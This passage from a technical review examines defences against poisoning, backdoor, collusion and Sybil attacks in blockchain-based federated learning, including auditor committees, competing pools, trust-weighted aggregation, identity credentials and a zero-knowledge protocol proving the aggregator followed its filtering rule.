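A committee can use common test data instead. In Zhang, Hua and Qian's *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (2023), participants exchange models directly with their neighbours and can ask a group of auditors to check a model first. The auditors put up collateral and test the model on a public dataset that participants contributed. A smart contract discards results far from the majority, averages the rest, and rejects the model if this average is more than two standard deviations below the recent mean. At least two thirds of the auditors must sign the verdict.

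Zhang and colleagues take the two-thirds requirement from Byzantine consensus. It prevents a hostile third of the committee from forcing a verdict, but it doesn't help if an attack is missing from the public data.

The simulation used 100 participants and two image datasets. When 30% of the participants were hostile, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 0.73% with the auditors' reputation system and by 10.28% without it. On photographs, accuracy fell by 2.49% with the system and by 19.20% without it. One attacker that misbehaved in only five rounds kept its place until about round 95. All the reported attacks came from participants rather than auditors.

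*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has all voters use the same detector. Each participant trains an isolation forest, a method for spotting unusual records, on statistics about how a model's gradients behave on a clean public dataset. The participants then elect one of these forests by encrypted ballot. Each participant runs every update through the elected forest and publishes a signed list of verdicts. An update needs more than half of the votes to be accepted.

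If 100 honest participants run the same forest on the same data, they should reach the same verdict, so their votes amount to one opinion. The vote shows that they ran the test correctly, which is useful when nobody trusts a central server, but it can't correct the forest's mistakes.

Carney and colleagues tested FIDELIS on pictures of cats and dogs, with attackers relabelling dogs as cats. The shared model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% of participants attacking. The judge performed less well, with an F1 mostly around 70–75%. The researchers report no run without the judge, so it is hard to tell how much of the 98% came from filtering and how much from the model's pretraining on images.

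Auditors can test updates on public or private data, and both have drawbacks. With public data, anyone can repeat a test, so an auditor who reports a very different accuracy is probably faulty or lying. But attackers can study the same data, and every auditor's test has the same gaps. Private data covers more kinds of traffic and is harder to game, but an honest auditor may then disagree with the rest for a good reason, and a rule that fines the minority will punish that auditor.

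### Making pools compete

*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) builds the defence into consensus. It starts from Proof of Federated Learning, an earlier scheme in which blockchain nodes compete by training models instead of solving proof-of-work puzzles. The scheme divides participants into separate pools, and a miner in each pool averages the members' updates. The miners then submit their models, and the most accurate one on a public validation set goes on the chain as the next shared model.

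An attacker in one pool can't affect the models from the others, so a pool without attackers should win. Resilient Federated Chain also lets miners use a robust aggregation rule such as Krum within each pool, and lets the network choose the winner by a measure other than accuracy, such as loss or F1.

García-Márquez and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, with 75 participants in each round. Attackers flipped labels or planted a backdoor, and enlarged their updates to overwhelm the average. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, when attackers flipped labels and the winner was chosen by loss.

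| Method | No attack | Attackers in one pool | Attackers in every pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no pools | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| Averaging within competing pools | 96% | 96% | 16% |
| Krum, no pools | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Krum within competing pools | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Competition worked very well as long as at least one pool had no attackers. Once every pool contained an attacker, Krum provided the protection, and on this dataset it did equally well without pools. On clothing images, however, the pools added four percentage points to Krum's accuracy.

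The chance that at least one pool has no attackers falls quickly as the number of attackers grows. If the 75 participants are split at random into five pools of 15, that chance is 96% with five attackers. With 15 attackers, only a fifth of the participants, it is about 12%.

The backdoor results are harder to interpret. On handwritten digits with attackers in one pool, the model trained with Krum and competing pools still gave the attacker's chosen answer in 78% of the backdoor tests, compared with 96% under plain averaging. García-Márquez and colleagues count this as a successful defence because the loss on those tests was very high, about 17. They interpret the high loss as low confidence in the model's answers, and suggest that a confidence threshold would filter out those answers.

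An average loss of 17 is no evidence that the model had low confidence in the attacker's answer in the 78% of tests where the backdoor worked, assuming the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for classifiers. If the model picks the attacker's answer out of ten, it must give that answer a probability of at least 0.1, so the loss on that test is at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The high average must therefore come mainly from the 22% of tests in which the backdoor failed. The attack may still have been weaker than it looks. All the defences scored between 74% and 81%, which could mean that the test set included many images without the trigger. A backdoor score for an unattacked model would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

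Discarding all but one pool in each round limits what the shared model can learn about attacks that few participants have seen. If network B is the only participant with examples of floods, the model can learn about floods only in rounds that B's pool wins. Those examples help the pool win only if the validation set also contains floods. García-Márquez and colleagues accept some loss of diversity in order to keep poisoned updates out.

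### Weighting updates by trust

In *FedBlock* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that attacked DÏoT), verifiers score each participant's update as malicious (0), unsure (½) or benign (1), based on changes in the network's last layer. A smart contract keeps a running average of each participant's scores. Instead of a contest or majority vote, it uses this trust score and the amount of data to weight that participant's updates.

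Averaging the scores lets dishonest verifiers affect the result even when a majority vote would overrule them. If three verifiers score a hostile update 0 and a fourth falsely reports 1, a majority vote would still exclude the update, but averaging raises its trust score to 0.25. False scores can also mislead honest verifiers, because part of FedBlock's test divides updates into two clusters and treats the one containing the least trusted participant as malicious.

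In tests on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 1% of the time when all verifiers were honest, 58% when 10% of them reversed their scores, and 73% when 20% did. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 84%.

The researchers then accepted only participants with trust scores above ½ as verifiers, which brought the backdoor's success rate back to 0.5%. This works against attackers who also submit poisoned updates, because their trust scores fall. But a participant's trust score depends on its updates, not on how it scores others, so one that always trained honestly could stay a verifier while reporting false scores for its partners' updates. Nguyen and colleagues leave how to detect dishonest verifiers and reward honest ones to future work.

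### Copying other voters, and colluding with them

Dong and colleagues argue that their penalties make dishonest voting irrational. Let $r$ be the share of hostile voters on a panel and $\gamma$ the stake. If the hostile voters are a minority, each loses $\gamma$. If they are a majority, they divide the honest voters' stakes and each gains $\gamma(1-r)/r$. The paper averages over all values of $r$:

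$$\int_0^{0.5} -\gamma\,dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\,dr \approx -0.31\,\gamma .$$

An attacker who always votes dishonestly thus loses tokens on average. But the calculation assumes that every value of $r$ is equally likely and that attackers vote the same way regardless of $r$. Colluding attackers who know how many of them are on the panel could vote honestly when they are outnumbered and dishonestly when they have a majority, and would then profit each time they cheated. Some attackers may also be willing to lose their stake to get ransomware past a detector.

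Colluders are more likely to control a small panel. If 20 of 50 participants are hostile, a random panel of five has a hostile majority 31% of the time. A panel of 45 can never have one, but it requires nearly every participant to test every model.

In a separate test with honest proposers, dishonest voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. Dong and colleagues then assumed in their main experiments that attackers would vote honestly, so the results in the table above do not cover attackers who both poison updates and vote for them.

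Honest but lazy voters are also a problem. If everyone else accepts every model, a voter can do the same without testing and lose nothing, while a voter that tests a model, finds a fault and rejects it loses its stake. The payments reward agreement with the majority, so they encourage accuracy only if most voters run the test. Zhang and colleagues' collateral has a similar effect, because their contract treats auditors who repeatedly disagree with the majority as malicious.

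When votes are public as they arrive, late voters can copy early ones. FIDELIS encrypts the ballots for choosing the judge to prevent manipulation, but its later verdicts on updates are public. Alternatively, each voter can first post a hash of its vote combined with a random number, then reveal both after voting closes. With either method, a voter can still guess that the majority will accept, as it usually does, and colluders can still agree on their votes beforehand.

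### One attacker with many identities

All of these schemes count participants, so they are vulnerable to Sybil attacks. If joining is free, an attacker can open enough accounts to win any vote. Requiring a stake makes this expensive only if tokens are expensive. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, every participant started with 64 tokens, but a real system that gave newcomers free tokens would give an attacker more to stake with each new account. If members have to buy their tokens, anyone with enough money can buy votes.

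The alternative is to check who is joining. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) describes such a check for hospitals. A licensing board or similar authority inspects a hospital's documents and signs a credential that ties the hospital to one blockchain address until an expiry date. In each round, the hospital posts a hash of its update. The smart contract accepts hashes only from addresses with a valid credential, and the aggregator uses only updates that match an accepted hash.

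The researchers divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, and then added fake participants that trained on real records with the labels reversed. The table shows AUC after 50 rounds. FoolsGold is a defence that gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another.

| Defence | 5 fake participants | 10 fake participants |
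|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median and Krum failed once half of the participants were fake. FoolsGold did well in this test because the fakes all had the same aim and sent similar updates. In another test, the fakes sent random parameters and each added its own noise. Their updates were less alike than those of the honest hospitals, so FoolsGold shifted all the weight to them, and AUC fell to 0.464 with only five fakes. The identity check does not depend on what an update contains, and it rejected all 15,785 hashes that fake participants submitted during training.

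It depends on the authority, because a careless or corrupt one could issue credentials to hospitals that don't exist. The ledger would show which addresses the authority had approved, but someone would still have to notice that some belonged to no real hospital.

Tertulino and colleagues also point out that ordinary digital certificates, checked by the aggregator, would keep out fake participants just as well with less overhead. The ledger's advantage is that members can check whom the system admitted and which updates it accepted without relying on the aggregator's logs. They recommend certificates for a group that already trusts one operator.

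### When an admitted member is compromised

Like any signing key, a credential still works for an intruder who has taken over its owner's computers. The home gateways in the attack on DÏoT would also have passed an identity check.

Tertulino and colleagues measured the effect by having the largest hospitals reverse their own labels. With one hospital doing this, the identity check followed by plain averaging had a mean AUC of 0.746 over three runs, and one run fell to 0.480. With two, the mean was 0.411. Replacing the average with the median kept AUC at about 0.89 in both cases.

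The two defences complement each other, because the identity check prevents an attacker from creating a majority and the median limits what a minority can do. But the hostile hospitals in the test made only a crude attack on overall performance, and the researchers did not test a backdoor or collusion between insiders.

Organisations that pass identity checks as separate members may not be independent of one another. If the same contractor manages the servers of six out of ten members, an intruder who breaks into the contractor's systems gets six valid keys, enough to control the median and win every vote.

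## Proving that the aggregator followed the rules: a 2026 protocol

Identity checks and votes limit who can influence the shared model, but an aggregator still has to compute it. In the designs so far, anyone who wanted to check the aggregator's work had to open the updates and repeat the calculation. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that avoids this. Participants publish sealed versions of their updates on an append-only board, such as a blockchain. The aggregator filters the updates, averages the accepted ones, and publishes a proof that it did both according to the agreed rule. Anyone who can read the board can check the proof without seeing the updates.

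### Sealed values that add up

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The protocol uses Pedersen commitments, which, unlike hashes, add up. Let $G$ and $H$ be two public points on an elliptic curve. To commit to a value $m$, a participant picks a random number $o$ and publishes

$$c = mG + oH .$$

The participant opens the commitment by revealing $m$ and $o$. Until then, nobody can learn anything about $m$ from $c$, because every possible $m$ matches $c$ for some $o$. The participant cannot later open $c$ with a different $m$, because finding a second matching pair would require knowing which multiple of $G$ equals $H$, and nobody knows a practical way to compute that.

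If one participant publishes $2G + 5H$ and another $3G + 9H$, anyone can add the two to get $5G + 14H$, a commitment to the sum $2 + 3 = 5$.

These commitments suit a permanent ledger because they hide the updates even from a future quantum computer. A quantum computer could help someone open a commitment to a false value, but only if the computer existed during the round.

### Proofs about hidden numbers

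*SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning (Korneev and Ramon, 2024), lists three properties of a zero-knowledge proof. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, a false statement has a negligible chance of being accepted, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

As a simple example, suppose the prover wants to show that it knows the number $x$ that gives the public point $P = xG$.

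1. The prover picks a random $t$ and publishes $T = tG$.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge $e$.
3. The prover answers with $s = t + ex$, and the verifier checks that $sG = T + eP$.

The random $t$ hides $x$ in the answer. A prover who doesn't know $x$ could prepare for one challenge but not for two, because valid answers $s$ and $s'$ to different challenges $e$ and $e'$ would let the prover compute $x = (s - s')/(e - e')$. The prover can compute the challenge as a hash of $T$ and the whole public statement, which removes the need for a live verifier. The statement includes the round number, so a proof from round 7 fails in round 8.

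The protocol combines many statements like this one about sums, products and comparisons.

### The similarity test in two dimensions

Each participant scales its update to length 1, commits to every parameter of the scaled update, and commits separately to the original length. It sends the openings to the aggregator, which therefore sees everything. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates $u_i$ to get a reference $r$ and measures how closely each update points in the same direction:

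$$\cos(r, u_i) = \frac{r \cdot u_i}{\lVert r \rVert\,\lVert u_i \rVert} .$$

It accepts updates that reach a public threshold $\tau$. Suppose four participants train a model with two parameters, and the threshold is 0.9. The scaled updates below add up to (1.6, 1.2), which has length 2.

| Participant | Scaled update | Product with reference | Similarity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.00 | 1.00 | Accept |
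| X | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.92 | 0.96 | Accept |
| Y | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.00 | 1.00 | Accept |
| Z | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.92 | −0.96 | Reject |

Square roots and divisions are awkward to handle in a proof, so the protocol checks two conditions that together are equivalent to the original test, $(r \cdot u_i)^2 \ge \tau^2 \lVert r \rVert^2$ and $r \cdot u_i \ge 0$. X meets the first condition because 3.69 is greater than 3.24. Z also meets it, because squaring removes the minus sign, but fails the second.

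The aggregator's proof has three parts. The first shows that the products and the length of the reference are consistent with the participants' commitments. The second shows that each participant's hidden bit is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The third shows that the aggregator multiplied each update by its bit and its original length, added up the results, and divided by the sum of the bits. If W, X and Y all had length 5, their original updates were (4, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the average is (3.67, 3.33).

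Nobody opens the bits, so outsiders do not learn which updates the filter rejected, or how many. This denies attackers feedback that would help them stay just within the threshold. But an honest participant also cannot find out that the filter rejected its update, perhaps because no other participant had seen a flood. In the smart-city design, by contrast, a quarantined district could see the reason and appeal.

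### The guarantee and its assumptions

Lesaignoux and colleagues prove that an aggregator with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for a wrong result. The right result is the one that the published rule gives for the complete final set of submissions in that round. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The commitments and proof systems are secure, and the hash that generates the challenges behaves like a random function.
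- Nobody can forge a submission or move it to another round, and each eligible participant can make only one valid submission per round.
- The board is append-only, and everyone agrees on which submissions it held at the deadline.
- The aggregator does not help a participant pass off a wrongly scaled update, or else participants prove that they scaled their updates correctly.

Signatures can enforce one submission per key. The paper also suggests group signatures, which show that a member signed without revealing which one, but expose any member that submits twice in a round. Neither method determines who is eligible, so the protocol still relies on whoever admits the members.

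The agreed final set matters just as much, because the power to leave someone out moves from the aggregator to whoever runs the board. If the board's operators keep an honest submission off the board until the deadline has passed, the proof will be valid without that submission. On a Fabric network with Raft, a dishonest orderer might also show different sets to different nodes.

The last assumption is needed because the similarity test is accurate only if every scaled update has length 1. An update with a true similarity of 0.5 but a length of 2 would score 1.0. The aggregator normally checks the lengths, so exploiting this requires its help.

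The table shows what the protocol does about a dishonest aggregator if the assumptions hold.

| Action | Effect of the protocol |
|---|---|
| Publish an invented result | The proof fails. |
| Drop, replace or reweight an update | The proof fails, because verifiers build the statement from every submission on the board. |
| Reuse an update from an earlier round | The proof fails, because each signature covers the round number. |
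| Overstate the number of members or examples | Members are countable on the board, and all accepted updates have equal weight. |
| Send participants different models | Participants can check their copy against public commitments. |
| Read the updates | None. |
| Refuse to finish a round | None. |

Korneev and Ramon found that in some earlier signature-based schemes, a server could reuse old updates by combining signed values from previous rounds and still pass the check.

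The aggregator can still read every update and try to reconstruct the training data, a problem Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately leave aside. In the basic version, the aggregator aborts the round if any scaled update has the wrong length, and opens the faulty commitments to show why. One hostile participant could therefore stop a round on purpose, as in one version of HBFL. If participants had to prove that they had scaled their updates correctly, the others could presumably discard a bad submission before the round closed.

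### Correct proofs of bad decisions

A valid proof shows that the aggregator applied the filter correctly. A poisoned update that passes the filter goes into the average, and the proof is still valid. With a threshold of 0.9, an update may point up to 26 degrees away from the reference.

The test may be even looser, because it seems to compare whole sets of parameters rather than just the changes from training. Suppose the shared model is (10, 0) and an attacker adds (0, 1), a change at right angles to it. The resulting model, (10, 1), still has a similarity of 0.995 to the original.

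The filter also ignores the length of an update, even though length affects the average. If Y's update in the example had length 500 instead of 5, its similarity would still be 1.00, but the average would jump from (3.67, 3.33) to about (136, 102). The paper sets no limit on length beyond the ranges that keep the arithmetic from overflowing. Adding one should take little extra computation, since it requires only one more comparison per participant.

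An optional version sets the threshold at the average similarity, which can reject honest participants even when there are no attackers. If Z left the example, X would fall slightly below the average of the remaining three. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that this could exclude up to half of the honest participants, and they describe an extra test to decide whether to split the group. Their accuracy experiments used a fixed threshold.

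### Accuracy under attack

The experiments covered six attacks, with 10% to 40% of participants hostile. The data were tweets, synthetic tables and images of handwritten characters, with no network traffic. The next table shows how much accuracy each method lost on average, compared with plain averaging without an attack. *FLAegis* (2025) is an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, who consider it impractical to prove that an aggregator followed its rules.

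| Dataset | 2026 protocol | FLAegis | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Tweets | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Synthetic tables | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| Mean | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.041 |

(The median's figure for handwritten characters follows from its mean and the other two values.)

The protocol's small lead over the median comes entirely from the handwritten-character dataset; on the other two datasets, the median lost less accuracy. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that a rule simple enough for the aggregator to prove it was followed need not be much worse than the usual alternatives. Three other defences that try to identify hostile participants did far worse, with mean losses between 0.10 and 0.22.

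Some results were weaker than the averages. In the worst case described, on the synthetic tables with 40% of participants hostile, accuracy fell from 0.92 to about 0.80.

On the handwritten characters, the filter classified every participant correctly under five of the six attacks. In the sixth, Min-sum, attackers push their updates as far as they can while staying within the normal spread. Against this attack, the filter classified about 91% of participants correctly when 10% were hostile, and 81% when 40% were hostile. The 19% it misclassified could be nearly half of the attackers, nearly a third of the honest participants, or a mix, because the paper does not separate the two kinds of error.

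The perfect score against the Mimic attack is puzzling, because hostile participants in that attack copy an honest participant's update. An exact copy has the same similarity as the original, so the filter must accept both or reject both. Rounding or inexact copying may explain the score.

The attacks all aimed to reduce overall accuracy. The threat model includes backdoors, but the team did not test any.

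### Why sorting and clustering are hard to prove

An ordinary program can compare two numbers and skip the branch it does not need, but visibly skipping a branch in a proof would reveal something about the hidden numbers. The proof therefore has to cover both branches and allow for the largest number of steps that any input could require. Even a single comparison takes a lot of computation, since the prover typically has to break the difference between the numbers into bits to prove that it isn't negative.

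Proving the median takes many comparisons. Suppose 100 participants train a model with 2,000 parameters. A prover could avoid repeating the sort by naming the median of each parameter and showing that half of the values lie on either side. That would still take about 100 comparisons per parameter, or 200,000 in all. The similarity test takes two per participant, or 200, plus some smaller range checks for rounding the average.

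Krum also requires a lot of computation, because it measures the distance between every pair of updates. With 100 participants, it compares 4,950 pairs, while the similarity test makes 100 comparisons, one between each update and a single reference. Clustering methods such as K-means repeat their steps until the groups stop changing, and the number of repetitions depends on the data.

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses several servers to reduce the computation that sorting requires. The servers jointly generate an encrypted random number that none of them knows. Each participant multiplies its update by this hidden number and sends the encrypted product to the servers. They compute on the encrypted values and together decrypt only the intermediate results, which the number still masks. If the hidden number is 7, the values 3, 5 and 4 become 21, 35 and 28, and the servers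 can sort them in the ordinary way because the order has not changed. Kasyap and colleagues used this method to run Krum, the trimmed mean and a rule based on a trusted reference update.

The servers check one another's arithmetic, and an honest server withholds its part of the decryption if a check fails. The method therefore needs at least one honest server. It hides individual updates unless all the servers collude. A participant working with a server could otherwise find the secret multiplier by dividing the masked version of its own value by the original, so the protocol also adds small random offsets. The servers still learn more than the order of the values, because masking leaves the ratios between them almost unchanged.

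### Minutes and megabytes

Lesaignoux and colleagues built a prototype in Python and ran it on a laptop processor. It created and verified proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes.

In the accuracy tests described in the appendix, the network for the synthetic tables has layers of 60, 128, 64 and 5 neurons, for a total of 16,389 parameters including biases. The first three layers of the image network alone have about 33,000. Intrusion detectors can be much smaller. HBFL's has just under 2,000 parameters, and the MultiChain autoencoder has 3,000 weights.

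The prototype's settings also limit the size of the models in the cost tests. The proofs work with whole numbers modulo a large prime $q$, and results must not wrap around. For $d$ parameters, $N$ participants and $\lambda$ bits of precision, the paper requires

$$d^2 N^2\, 2^{8\lambda} < q/2 .$$

The prototype used a $q$ of about $2^{224}$ and 23 bits of precision, so $dN$ has to stay below about 740,000. If the benchmarks stayed within this limit, a test with 100 participants used at most about 7,400 parameters. The measurements therefore apply to models about the size of a small intrusion detector. A few minutes per round looks realistic for such a detector, and an operator who retrains it every night could probably accept that.

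For larger models the paper has only estimates, based on faster software and a cloud server:

| Parameters | Participants | Creating the proof | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The first two rows are inconsistent. By the paper's count of operations, almost all the work of creating a proof grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters should therefore take nearly ten times as long, but the reported time is 1.4 times as long.

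Storage may become a problem sooner than time. Each parameter needs its own commitment of about 33 bytes on a 256-bit curve. For HBFL's detector and 100 participants, the commitments take up about 6.6 megabytes per round, not counting proofs. For a million parameters and 1,000 participants, they take up 33 gigabytes, far too much to copy to every node of a blockchain each round.

### Earlier attempts to prove the training

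Some earlier researchers tried to verify the participants instead of the aggregator, using verifiable off-chain computation. In this method, one party runs a program outside the blockchain and submits the result with a proof. A smart contract checks the proof, so the nodes do not all have to repeat the computation.

In *Advancing Blockchain-based Federated Learning through Verifiable Off-chain Computations* (Heiss, Grünewald and colleagues, 2022), each participant proved that it had trained its model correctly. Contracts on a simulated Ethereum network then verified the proofs and averaged the models. The models recognised physical activities from wearable sensor data, and each had nine inputs, six outputs and only 60 parameters. Even so, creating a proof took 40 seconds and 4.4 gigabytes of memory for a batch of ten records, and 168 seconds and 17.5 gigabytes for a batch of 40, which is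 too much for a household gateway.

The proof also did not show that the data were sound. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that false data would corrupt the model despite a valid proof. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) adds proofs that the data came from a trusted source. These proofs would stop a participant from inventing records, but they would not have stopped the attack on DÏoT, where real devices on the home network sent real malware traffic.

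Research on verifying the aggregator, by contrast, commonly assumed that participants upload truthful updates, as Zhang and Yu note in *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022). *zkFL-Health* (2025) describes a system for medical data in which the aggregator proves that it averaged the committed updates according to the agreed policy, and a smart contract checks the proof. According to Lesaignoux and colleagues, the few schemes that combined robustness with verification did not verify the filtering decisions.

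*LiteChain* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "verifiable" in a weaker sense, for a system in which elected cluster heads combine models and vote on one another's blocks. Its security depends on enough voters being honest. *Nautilus* (2026) criticises existing blockchain designs for using the chain only to store evidence. Its own design uses short zero-knowledge proofs in a hierarchy of vehicles, edge servers and a cloud.

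### Extending the proof to many cluster aggregators

Lesaignoux and colleagues leave systems with several aggregators to future work. The simplest extension would have each cluster aggregator prove its own filtering and averaging. Its output is already a set of commitments, so the top-level aggregator could use them as inputs to a second proof. The cluster results would need rescaling to length 1 before the next similarity test, with a proof of correct rescaling. The rule of one submission per participant would also have to apply across the whole system, or a device within reach of two aggregators could be counted twice.

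The proof would prevent a cluster aggregator from inventing its result, but it would not stop hostile devices from taking over a cluster. If six of the ten devices in a cluster are hostile, an honest aggregator could still produce a valid proof for a poisoned average.

A two-pass version could avoid that weakness by applying the same filter to every update. In the first pass, each cluster aggregator would sum its members' scaled updates and share the result with the other aggregators. Together, these sums would give the same reference that a single aggregator would compute. In the second pass, each aggregator would test its own members' updates against that reference and pass on the sum of the accepted updates, with a commitment to the number accepted. The final average would match the single-aggregator result, apart from rounding, and each aggregator would read only its own members' updates.

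Researchers have already proposed parts of this protocol. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes that nodes commit to local sums and that auditors combine these commitments into one for the global sum. Verifiers would still have to check a proof from every cluster. A recursive proof, which *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025) describes as one proof that verifies several others, could reduce this to a single check. In 2024, Korneev and Ramon considered efficient recursive proofs for federated learning an open research question.

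The two-pass version would also let one aggregator that failed to report hold up the whole round, because nobody could compute the reference until every cluster had reported its sum. A deadline would help, as it would in HBFL, but the round would then lose every honest update from that aggregator's cluster.
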